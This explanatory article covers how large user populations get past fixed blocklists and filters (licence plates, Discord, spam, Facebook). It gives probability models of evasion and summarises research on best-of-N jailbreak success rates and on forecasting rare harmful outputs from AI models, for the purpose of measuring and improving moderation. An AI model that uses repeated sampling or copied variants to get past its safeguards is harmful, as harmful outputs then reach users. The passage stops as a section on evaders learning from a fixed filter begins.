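# How large user populations evade fixed blocklists and content filters, and what this implies for moderating AI output

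## Fixed filters and the ways to measure evasion

A content filter is a rule or program that checks text or an image and determines whether it may appear. Motor vehicle agencies filter personalised license plates, game companies filter usernames and chat, social networks filter posts, and AI companies filter what their models write. Some people try to get around each of these filters by misspelling a forbidden word, spacing out its letters or agreeing on a substitute. These altered forms, which readers still understand, are called variants.

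A fixed filter is a list, a set of rules or a trained model that does not change during the period under study. Most operators update their filters eventually, but between updates the public tries one string after another against the same filter. A larger public makes more attempts and should therefore produce more evasion, but evasion can be measured in several ways, and these measures need not rise together.

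### How a filter decides

The simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of forbidden strings that lets everything else pass. Suppose a chat service forbids the invented insult "drom". Under exact matching, the filter compares each whole word with the list, so it blocks "drom" but not "droms" or "dr0m" with a zero.

Partial matching looks for the forbidden string inside longer ones. In the chat platform Discord's *Auto Moderation*, the people who run each community can set a keyword to match a whole word, the start or end of a word, or any part of the message. Matching ignores capitalization. An entry for "drom" set to match anywhere catches "droms", but it also catches "syndrome" and "hippodrome" and still misses "dr0m".

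Normalisation deals with that by undoing common disguises before the comparison. The filter turns 0 into o, deletes spaces and punctuation, and only then consults the list, so that "dr0m", "D.R.O.M." and "d r o m" all become "drom". Lookalike letters from other alphabets need a much larger table of substitutions. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard catalogue of characters, publishes one for spotting spoofed names, such as "paypal" with a Cyrillic a. Its procedure reduces a string to a "skeleton":

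1. Split accented characters into a base letter and a mark.
2. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with the representative of its lookalike class.
4. Repeat the splitting of step 1.

Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical. So if A looks like B and B looks like C, the procedure also treats A and C as alike, even where a reader would not. The Consortium accepts that the test may therefore be "overly inclusive". Deleting spaces can also create false matches by joining letters from separate words. For example, "Paris and Rome" becomes "parisandrome", which contains "drom".

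List-writers can get a similar effect with patterns. In Microsoft's *Quickstart* for its text blocklists, an entry is either a plain string or a regular expression, a formula that can accept several alternatives at each position, so one entry can cover dozens of spellings. Discord also recommends regular expressions against deliberate misspellings. But patterns and normalisation only catch disguises that someone foresaw, so an unanticipated phonetic spelling such as "drahm" can still get through.

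An allowlist reverses the default: it names what may pass and refuses everything else. Colorado has a small one for the characters on its license plates. According to Axios' *Why vanity license plates in Colorado were rejected in 2021*, applicants may use capital letters, digits other than zero, spaces, dashes and periods, which rules out a zero standing in for an O. An allowlist of whole words stops "drahm" and every other new spelling. It also refuses every harmless name that nobody thought to add, and it fails if users agree that an ordinary permitted word, say "drum", now means "drom". (Discord's "allow list" is something else, a set of exceptions to a blocklist.)

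The table follows several strings through these filters. The allowlist in it holds ordinary dictionary words and place names.

| What the user types | Exact match | Partial match | Normalisation, then partial match | Allowlist of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drom | blocks | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| dr0m | passes | passes | blocks | blocks |
| d r o m | passes | passes | blocks | blocks |
| drahm | passes | passes | passes | blocks |
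| drum (meaning "drom") | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| syndrome | passes | blocks | blocks | passes |
| Paris and Rome | passes | passes | blocks | passes |

A classifier is trained on texts that people have labelled, instead of relying on a list. It gives each new text a score, and the filter blocks any text that scores at or above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter might block "you are such a drom" at 0.95 and "you utter drahm" at 0.7, because the surrounding words look like an insult, but pass "Nice one, drum" at 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would catch that message but also block many harmless remarks about drums, and such false alarms become a serious constraint at scale.

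Microsoft offers a filter of this kind for AI models. It checks what the user types and what the model writes back (output moderation). Its classifiers sort text into four categories (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm) and four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high). By default, the filter blocks text rated medium or high and allows text rated low. A mildly hateful answer can therefore reach the user even when the filter works as configured. Whether that counts as a miss depends on whose policy one applies. Customers can also run a blocklist alongside the classifiers, and the service then returns any matching entries with the severity scores.

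### Colorado's two-step check

Many operators combine software with human review. Colorado's Division of Motor Vehicles compares each request for a personalised plate with a database of offensive or reserved combinations. Axios reports that the system automatically refuses exact matches and sends partial matches to staff. For questionable terms that are not on the list, three managers review the request and the majority decides, according to 9News' *Here are the license plates the DMV says are too naughty*. If DROM were on the list, the software would refuse a request for DROM and send MYDROM to staff. Catching DRAHM would depend on an employee noticing that it sounds like DROM.

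Most terms on the licence plate blocklist seem to have nothing to do with offence. The Colorado Sun (2023) put the list at 42,000 terms, but 9News found that about 40,000 of them are four-letter combinations, including KYLE and VOTE, that are blocked because of how ordinary plates are numbered.

Denver7 reported that after 2023 Colorado added that year's rejected requests to its list, so the filter now automatically refuses strings that once needed a human decision. The list is therefore fixed only between additions, and comparisons across years reflect both the public's behaviour and the agency's changes to the list.

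### Exposure and three measures of evasion

Exposure is the number of attempts a filter has faced. It grows with the number of users and with time. Only violating attempts matter for measuring evasion, meaning those that a well-informed reviewer applying the operator's policy would refuse.

The miss rate is the share of violating attempts that pass the filter, so it is 5% if 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed. The chance of at least one miss is the probability that one or more of n violating attempts pass. This is the measure that matters to an agency worried about a newspaper printing a photograph of even one miss. The number of different variants that pass matters to whoever updates the list, because 50 successes need only one new entry if they share a spelling but may need 50 if every spelling is different.

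A hypothetical log of 1,000 violating attempts against an unchanged filter illustrates how measures of evasion can diverge. At first, a few enthusiasts experiment with spellings. Then newcomers arrive, and most of them type the plain word. Finally, people learn that one variant works and copy it, which is known as reuse.

| Attempts | Number that pass | Miss rate | New passing variants | Passing variants so far |
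|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 20 | 10% | 12 | 12 |
| 201–600 | 20 | 5% | 8 | 20 |
| 601–1,000 | 200 | 50% | 0 | 20 |

From the first stretch to the second, the miss rate halves while the number of passing variants rises from 12 to 20. In the last stretch, the miss rate rises tenfold, though nobody finds a new variant that passes. Only the mix of attempts changes, since the filter stays the same throughout. A miss rate depends on both the filter and the population using it, so a rate measured on one population may be badly wrong for another.

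A single log does not directly show the chance of at least one miss, because in that log a miss either happened or did not. Splitting the log into batches gives a rough estimate. Suppose a log of 1,000 attempts has an overall miss rate of 24%. When it is split into 100 batches of ten, 69 batches contain a miss, and when it is split into ten batches of a hundred, all ten do. The estimated chance rises from 69% to 100% only because the batches are larger. Probability theory supplies formulas for how this chance grows with the number of attempts.

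If the filter and the policy stay fixed, the chance of at least one miss and the number of variants that have ever passed can only rise or stay level as attempts accumulate. The miss rate can rise or fall.

### Why the miss rate is hard to observe

Every attempt in the invented log has a correct label, but real operators have no such labels. They record what the filter blocks, but they record a miss as just another permitted message or approved plate.

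The plates that Colorado's screening missed came to light by chance. The state approved two offensive plates, "KILLARY" for a pickup truck and "GAS EM" for an electric car, based on explanations the owners gave on the application form. The agency recalled them only after a television viewer asked why they had been approved, 9News reported. Journalists at the Denver weekly Westword photographed others over a year. The examples in Westword's *H3LLYES* include 420THC, a cannabis reference, although the state's criteria exclude drug references. Finds like these give a minimum count of the variants that pass, but not a miss rate, because nobody knows how many more such plates are on the road.

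Counts of refusals don't help much either. Axios obtained records of more than 25,000 denied submissions for 2021. For 2022, The Colorado Sun reported about 140 rejections and 35,346 applications, or roughly 0.4%. For 2023, Denver7 reported over 1,000 rejections and over 60,000 approvals. Drivers' behavior cannot have changed that much, and the 2021 figure almost certainly counts something different from the later ones. Even if the counts were consistent, a rise in refusals could come from more attempts or stricter reviewers, and the number of misses would still be unknown.

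Social networks publish more elaborate figures with the same gap. Meta's *Precision* describes an estimate of how much of the content the company acted on actually broke its rules. Staff review a sample of these posts again, which measures wrongful removals well but leaves out posts the company never acted on.

Facebook's "proactive rate", the share of removed content that the company found before any user reported it, caused a public dispute. Rosen (2021), writing for the company in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, reported that the rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%. Mark Zuckerberg had also told Congress that the company removes 94% of the hate speech it finds, but in leaked documents, internal researchers estimated that it removed less than 5% of all hate speech on the site, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower’s power*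 (2021). The company replied that the documents were selective and lacked context. ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* gives a narrower internal estimate, that automated removals covered posts responsible for 3 to 5% of views of hate speech. A spokesman objected that this left out other measures, such as ranking posts lower in the feed.

A company can have a high proactive rate and still remove few of the hateful posts on its platform. Suppose users write 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 50, of which its software found 47 and users reported three. The proactive rate is 94%, but 95% of the hateful posts are still up. Rosen conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and explained that Facebook sets a high threshold for automatic removal to avoid deleting posts that merely describe or condemn hate speech.

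Rosen preferred to measure prevalence, the share of all content views that go to violating content, which was about 0.05% for hate speech. Estimating it means sampling what people saw, including posts that no filter flagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this every day. According to the paper, user reports were not enough because many harms go under-reported, some users do not report content they were looking for, and rare categories yield too few reports for statistics. Across policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

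Pinterest is more likely to sample items with many views and high risk scores from its safety models, since a purely random sample would contain very few violations. It then divides each item's contribution to the estimate by the item's probability of selection, which corrects for the uneven sampling. Low-scoring items can still be selected, so the sample can include violations that the models missed. A language model labels the items, and people check some of its labels.

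Labelling errors matter a great deal when violations are rare. If the labeller catches a share r of true violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless items, Dobi and colleagues give the corrected prevalence as

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f).

If 0.05% of items violate a policy, and a labeller catches 90% of violations (r) but wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless items (f), the measured prevalence is about 0.145%. That is nearly three times the true figure, and most of it comes from false flags. Pinterest normally leaves its headline figure uncorrected and monitors r and f instead. It also keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential.

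Prevalence still does not measure the miss rate, because its denominator is all views, nearly all of them harmless, and a post seen 10,000 times counts 10,000 times. It can fall even if the filter has not improved, because fewer people post hateful things or because the ranking system shows their posts to fewer people. The miss rate is M / (M + B), where M is the number of violating items that passed and B is the number correctly blocked. An operator can estimate B by multiplying the total number of blocked items by the filter's precision. To estimate M, it would have to sample items instead of views.

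An outsider can audit a filter by submitting a prepared set of violating strings and counting how many pass. This directly measures the filter's miss rate on that set. How close that rate is to the miss rate for the public depends on how closely the strings resemble what the public types.

Discord warns moderators that, as a community "grows accustomed to your filters", some members may try to circumvent them. If they succeed and others copy them, the miss rate should rise, as it does at the end of the invented log, but a steady inflow of newcomers who type the plain word would lower it again. Discord gives no counts, and its warning could be true whether the miss rate rises, falls or stays flat. The question for the evidence is therefore whether an unchanged filter's miss rate rises with exposure, or whether only the chance of at least one miss and the number of variants that pass do.

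## Probability theory: how evasion grows with the number of attempts

In the simplest model of evasion, every violating attempt has the same probability p of passing the filter, and attempts are independent. The miss rate then stays at about p however many people try, while the probability of at least one miss approaches 1. Real attempts differ from this model because some forbidden expressions are harder to disguise than others and because people copy each other, which can raise the miss rate.

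### The chance of at least one miss

A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one passes, so

chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a filter lets through one violating attempt in 10,000.

| Attempts (n) | Expected number of misses (np) | Chance of at least one miss | Expected miss rate |
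|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.01% |

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of evading a filter, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is about 63%. A licensing agency may therefore approve its first offensive plate after years without trouble simply because it has processed more applications, even if its filter and the kind of applicants have not changed.

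The chance of at least one miss differs from the expected number of misses, though the two are easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers, in a footnote, an AI model that answers a million queries a day (n), each with a one-in-a-million chance (p) of a harmful output. The footnote approximates the chance of at least one harmful output in a day, 1 − (1 − p)^n, as np, which is 1. That approximation only works when np is well below 1. The model would produce an average of one harmful output a day, but about 37% of days would have none.

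The main experiment in that paper relies on the random variation in a language model's answers to the same question. Angell and colleagues put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small open models, 10,000 times each. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 answers per request, 74% had produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

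These figures may be too high, because another model judged the answers and its mistakes also accumulate with repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to have produced a harmful answer even if none had.

The formula also shows that a clean test proves little. If a tester submits n violating strings and the filter blocks them all, p could still be as high as about 3/n, since a filter with that p would block all n strings 5% of the time. After a clean test of 10,000 strings, p could therefore still be 3 in 10,000, or about 300 misses in a million attempts.

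A blocklist always treats the same string the same way, so p is the probability that the next person with something forbidden to say will choose a string that passes. The formula fails if people don't choose independently. Suppose the 10,000 attempts come from 1,000 groups of ten friends, and everyone in a group types the same string. Only 1,000 choices are then independent, so the chance of at least one miss falls from 63% to 9.5%. The expected number of misses is still one, because each string that gets through is now typed ten times.

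The formula is also accurate only if p stays constant. If people learn from refusals, later attempts are more likely to pass, and using a p measured at the start will underestimate the chance of evasion.

### Harder and easier targets

Let a target be anything that people try to get past a filter, such as a particular insult on a license plate or a particular forbidden request to an AI model. Each target has its own fixed probability p that an attempt passes. These probabilities differ because, for example, a long insult has more recognisable misspellings than a three-letter one. A target remains unbroken until an attempt at it passes.

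Statisticians often describe this variation with a Beta distribution, a curve for probabilities whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the share of targets whose p is below any value x is √x. Half of the targets then have a p below 0.25, a tenth below 0.01, and one in a hundred below 0.0001. The average p is a / (a + b), or 1/3.

The share of targets still unbroken after n tries at each is the average of (1 − p)^n over this distribution. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give the exact result and an approximation for large n:

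share unbroken = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + n) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + n)] ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × n^(−a).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a = 0.5 and b = 1, the constant in front of n^(−a) is 0.886. After 100 tries, about 0.886 / √100, or 8.9%, of the targets remain unbroken (the exact figure is 8.8%). If every target had the average p of 1/3, the unbroken share would be (2/3)^100, or about 2.5 in a billion billion.

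| Tries at each target | Unbroken if p varies (exact) | Unbroken if every p is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 8.8% | practically none |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | practically none |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | practically none |

The easy targets break within a few tries, and the ones left mostly have a very small p. After n = 100 tries, the average p among unbroken targets is a / (a + b + n), or about 0.5%, although no individual target has become harder.

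How the miss rate changes depends on which targets people keep trying. If they keep trying every target equally, including those they have already broken, a third of attempts pass at every stage. If they stop trying a target once they have broken it, the miss rate drops from 33% on the first try to about 0.5% on the 101st. An operator could easily mistake this drop for an improvement in the filter.

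A share that falls in proportion to n^(−a), where n is the number of tries, follows a power law. Each tenfold increase in tries divides the share by the same factor, which is √10, or about 3.2, when a = 0.5. Jailbreaks are inputs that get an AI model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. When researchers make repeated jailbreak attempts at each of a set of forbidden requests, the share of requests for which every attempt has failed falls roughly as a power law for most models.

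In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found it puzzling that the average failure rate follows a power law as attempts increase. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. They examined attempts on 159 harmful requests to several leading models of the time and found that each request did follow its own exponential curve, with the power law appearing only in the average across requests.

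Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation depends on how many very hard targets there are. After n tries, the survivors are roughly the targets whose per-try success probability p is below 1/n. If the share of targets with p below x is proportional to x^a when x is small, the share of survivors is roughly proportional to n^(−a). They proved this and, under mild conditions, the converse, that a power law in the average implies this distribution near p = 0. The rest of the distribution affects only the early part of the curve and the constant of proportionality.

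Llama 3 8B was an exception because its share of unbroken requests fell faster than any power law. The attackers broke every request within the permitted number of attempts, so the set contained no extremely hard requests to slow the decline.

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that power laws appear so often because test-set designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and because researchers are more interested in neat curves. Both reasons concern test sets, so the words that drivers want on their license plates might have a quite different spread.

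### The dispute over the power law

The exact shape of the curve matters for extrapolation. Feng and colleagues estimated a and b from 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, then predicted the share of requests for which an attack would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Across 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge, their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points.

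A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, was off by 12.04 points. It goes wrong on requests with no success in the first 100 attempts, because it sets their p to zero and so predicts that no attempt will ever succeed. Feng and colleagues also found that a ranking of attack methods can reverse with more attempts. One method was less successful than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

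In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the curve is a power law. In a power law, the exponent a is the same along the whole curve. Biroli tried each of 400 harmful requests up to 10,000 times and found that the exponent rose from 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. Doubling the number of attempts reduces the unbroken share by about 7% when the exponent is 0.1 and by 75% when it is 2.

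Biroli instead proposes that p follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. Extremely hard targets are then scarcer than under a Beta distribution, so the decline keeps getting steeper. Biroli fitted this model to 100 randomly altered versions of each request, with 300 answers to each version, then tested its predictions of the unbroken share in a separate run with up to 10,000 altered versions and one answer to each. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both language models tested, while those from the Beta method of Feng and colleagues were off by about 1.7 on one and nearly 2 on the other.

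Earlier in 2026, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan had reported that the power law eventually becomes an exponential decline. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test sets. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once attackers have broken nearly everything else, the average follows that request's exponential curve. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the 400 requests, the switch came later in larger subsets.

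Biroli's evidence has weaknesses too. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which ordinary chatbot users can't do. The labels were also poor. In a blind check on one model, human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the main automated judge's verdicts of "harmful". But they agreed with 79% of a stricter judge's verdicts, and the log-normal model still predicted better than the Beta model with the stricter labels.

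No finite number of attempts can fully settle whether some targets have a p of zero, because after 10,000 failures a p of one in a million is hard to distinguish from zero. If some do, the unbroken share will eventually level off. But the disagreement is mainly about extrapolation. Under either distribution, the unbroken share falls far more slowly than the average p would suggest, while each target's p stays constant. Both models assume that attempts at the same target are independent, so neither applies to an attacker who studies each refusal before trying again.

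### How copying raises the miss rate

Suppose that a share s of attempts copy a variant already known to pass. The remaining attempts are fresh and pass with probability p. Because the filter has not changed, every copy passes, and the overall miss rate r is

r = s + (1 − s)p.

With s = 0.3 and p = 0.01, r = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.307, or about 31%. If nobody copied, the filter's miss rate would be 1%. Halving p would lower r by only about a third of a percentage point. Adding the copied variants to the blocklist would lower r to 0.7% if people kept typing them, but the filter would then no longer be fixed.

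Solving the formula for the share of users who copy gives s = (r − p) / (1 − p), where r is the miss rate and p is the pass rate for fresh attempts. In the invented log of 1,000 attempts, the miss rate rose from 5% to 50% in the last stretch. If fresh attempts still passed 5% of the time, copying by about 47% of users would explain the whole increase.

Copying cannot make the first miss happen sooner, because users have nothing to copy until someone finds a variant that passes. It also slows the discovery of new variants. With s = 0.3, only 700 of every 1,000 attempts are fresh, so about seven fresh attempts pass instead of ten.

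Greater exposure nevertheless makes copying more likely, because it raises the chance that somebody has already found something to copy. Suppose everyone hears of the first success at once, and a share s of all later attempts copy it. The chance that a passing variant is available after n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so the expected miss rate on the next attempt is

p + s(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − p)^n].

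With s = 0.3 and p = 0.01, the miss rate is 1% on the first attempt, 20% after 100 attempts and 29% after 300, before levelling off at 31%. More users can therefore raise the miss rate of an unchanged filter, but only to a ceiling. When p is small, that ceiling depends almost entirely on how many people copy.

News of a real variant takes time to spread, so s would probably grow gradually instead of jumping to 30%. Newcomers who type the plain word would pull both s and p down. A copied jailbreak may also fail against an AI model, because the model's answers vary. If it works with probability c, the formula becomes r = sc + (1 − s)p. With c = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the miss rate is about 16%.

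### How often the next passing string will be new

An operator who has collected variants that pass the filter might want to know how much evasion would remain after blocking all of them. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate of this in 1953. It came out of his work with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts.

Suppose moderators review a random sample of the messages that a filter let through and find 50 violations.

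| Variant | Times seen |
|---|---|
| A | 20 |
| B | 12 |
| C | 7 |
| D | 3 |
| E | 2 |
| F, G, H, I, J and K | 1 each |

The Good–Turing estimate is the number of variants seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. Here it is 6/50, so there is about a 12% chance that the next passing violation will use a variant absent from the table. We can see why by removing one of the 50 messages at random and checking whether its variant occurs among the other 49. It will be missing only if the variant is one of F to K, the six seen once, which happens 12% of the time.

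If the operator blocks all eleven variants and people's habits stay the same, about 12% of the violations that used to pass should still pass. A miss rate of 31% would fall to just under 4%. The estimate does not show how many variants are left to find, since the 12% could come from a dozen fairly common spellings or thousands of rare ones.

On average the estimate is slightly too high, by at most 1/N for N observations. A single sample can be much further out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper on factual errors by AI models, gives a guarantee for any distribution. With 95% probability, the estimate is within

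1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N)

of the true value. For N = 50 this margin is 74 percentage points, which makes the guarantee useless, though the actual error will usually be far smaller. For N = 10,000 the margin is about 5 points. Even that is little help if the true share is 0.1%, and no estimator can promise a small relative error for every distribution, as *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out.

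*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the same fraction to software developers as a cautious bound on the risk to the next user. The bound is cautious only on average. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at or above the true value in only 53% of runs.

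If testers recalculate the figure every day and stop as soon as it looks low enough, they will tend to stop on a day when it is low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, devised an upper bound on the chance of meeting a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid however often testers check it. They tried it on records of coding agents, AI systems that write software, after sorting the agents' failures into 538 kinds. The bound fell below 10% after 3,045 sessions on average.

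The Good–Turing estimate and this stricter bound both require independent observations from a population that does not change. *STADS* (2018), which applied the estimate to automated software testing, warns of bias when a search program learns from its earlier results, because the probability of each discovery then changes during the search. People who evade filters also learn. Once the operator blocks variant A, some of its users will try other spellings, so more than 12% of the earlier evasion may survive.

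### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Good–Turing needs a record of misses. A company that is testing a new AI model may not have seen any, and its customers may send the model millions of times more queries than the testers did. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, showed that it is sometimes possible to forecast failures from a test in which none occurred. Their method has four steps:

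1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be one in a million even if no actual output has shown it.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of its rarity. The highest score among 1,000 queries, for example, has a rarity of about one in 1,000.
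4. Extend the line to the rarity that matters in deployment, such as one in 100,000.

Suppose the one-in-100 query has a p of 10^(−6) and the one-in-1,000 query has a p of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The one-in-10,000 query would then have a p of about 10^(−2.7), or 1 in 460, and the one-in-100,000 query about 10^(−1.8), or 1 in 60. So a developer who saw no failures among 1,000 queries should expect the riskiest of 100,000 to fail about once every 60 times someone sends it.

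Jones and colleagues tested the method with queries that a language model had written to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the forecast of the highest p was too low 34% of the time. An alternative that fitted a curve to all the scores, instead of just the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time.

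They also forecast the chance that at least one of n different queries would produce a particular harmful output. That chance is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms, which is the first formula with a separate p for each query. These forecasts were rougher, typically off by a factor of about 20 with 1,000 test queries.

The method requires test queries to come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and users not to adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may well adapt. Their largest deployments were also only a thousand times the size of the test, and the ratio for a popular chatbot would be far larger.

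*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be wrong even if nobody adapts. The forecast is accurate only if the highest scores continue along the same straight line beyond the range of the test, and the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million gets past a model's safeguards. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred.

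Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast of the highest probability was too low. The equivalent danger for a text filter is a type of disguise the testers never included, since they may learn little about it from the scores of familiar disguises.

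Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to avoid this kind of extrapolation by making the test more like deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took recent ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply in each, and counted how often it misbehaved. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, while the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

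For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. But it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Because this approach estimates rates, it is much less useful for very rare failures, and Williams and colleagues still consider stress tests crucial for those. They put the detection limit for a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 cases in 100,000. A failure ten times rarer would still have a 99.8% chance of occurring at least once in two million independent replies.

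## Theoretical limits on filtering and on evasion

An operator whose filter misses too much can add entries to the blocklist or lower the classifier's threshold. Neither will stop every variant, and both usually block more harmless text. Evaders are limited too, because their intended readers must still understand the message. How much they can disguise it depends on who those readers are.

### More variants than anyone can list

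A license plate with seven characters, each a letter or a digit, can carry 36^7 strings, or about 78 billion. A computer could store them all, but someone would have to decide which ones are offensive. At one string per second, a single reviewer would need almost 2,500 years.

Partial matching saves much of this work. A single entry for DROM blocks 4 × 36^3 = 186,624 strings, because DROM can start at any of four positions on the plate and the other three characters can be anything. A respelling such as DRAHM still needs its own entry.

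In 2004 Rob Cockerham, who ran a humorous website in Sacramento, counted the ways to spell Viagra, a word that spammers were constantly disguising. Brian Hayes retraces the calculation in American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007). Cockerham listed the possible substitutes for each letter, including 12 characters for the I and 17 for each A, and multiplied:

3 × 12 × 17 × 2 × 3 × 17 = 62,424 spellings.

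Cockerham then allowed any of 192 characters in each of the seven gaps before, between and after the letters. That multiplies the total by 192^7, giving 600,426,974,379,824,381,952, or about 6 × 10^20.

Hayes objected that most of these strings are unreadable because random characters in every gap obscure the word, but still thought there were at least a million readable spellings.

Spammers used far fewer spellings. Hayes read about 10,000 spam messages and found 113 spellings, then searched for those 113 in 88,324 spam messages collected over three years. The plain spellings were the most common. V1agra appeared more than 400 times, and many variants came in bursts lasting a few months, which suggests that a few senders kept reusing them. The full collection may contain more spellings, because Hayes searched it only for those 113. But a blocklist of those 113 would have covered every misspelling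 found in the first 10,000 messages. Evaders will never run out of variants, but we can't infer much from that about how many they use or how high the miss rate is.

### The cost of blocking more

In 1996 the internet provider AOL refused to register residents of Scunthorpe, an English industrial town, because its name contains an obscenity. AOL then announced that its systems would call the town "Sconthorpe", according to Vice's *Life on the Internet Is Hard When Your Last Name is ‘Butts’*. Programmers still call this kind of false alarm the Scunthorpe problem.

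Filters keep blocking legitimate words and names. A spam filter stopped members of the British Parliament from viewing the Sexual Offences Bill, and other filters flagged emails from London's Horniman Museum. ounapuu.ee's *The 'politsei' problem* (2025) describes a games site popular with children whose blocklist included a vulgar word found in "politsei", the Estonian word for police. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) reports that in 2019 the ride-hailing company Lyft turned away people who signed up under their real names. Licensing agencies wrongly refuse some license plates for similar reasons.

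Matching only whole words would stop a filter from blocking "Scunthorpe", but many whole words have both harmless and objectionable uses. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (1995), AOL banned the word "breast" in 1995, then relented after several days of protest by breast cancer patients.

A classifier can avoid many of these mistakes by taking the surrounding words into account. But when violations are rare, even a tiny false alarm rate means many wrongly blocked messages. Suppose a platform carries 1 billion messages, of which 10,000 break the rules. Its classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless messages.

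| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Violating messages | 9,500 | 500 |
| Harmless messages | 999,990 | 998,990,010 |

The filter wrongly blocks about a million messages, roughly 105 for every violation it catches. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000 for even half of the blocked messages to be real violations.

If lowering the threshold catches 400 of the remaining 500 violations but doubles the false alarm rate to 0.2%, the filter blocks another million harmless messages, or 2,500 for each extra violation caught. A blocklist's false alarm rate can also rise gradually as patterns are added. If each of 1,000 patterns matches one in a million harmless messages, and no two match the same message, the list blocks 0.1% of harmless messages.

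Human review of the blocked messages would help. Hayes reports that William Yerazunis, an expert on text classification, sorted his own mail into spam and legitimate messages with 99.84% accuracy. If reviewers erred on 0.16% of the million false alarms, they would leave about 1,600 harmless messages blocked. But at 30 seconds per message, the review would take about 8,400 hours. Messages that fool a classifier are also probably harder to judge than ordinary mail.

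Meta has been replacing human reviewers with AI. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees complained to The Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since 13% fewer false alarms in the example above would still leave about 870,000 harmless messages blocked.

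### What evaders can learn from a fixed filter

An evader who studies the filter can do better than one who only guesses.

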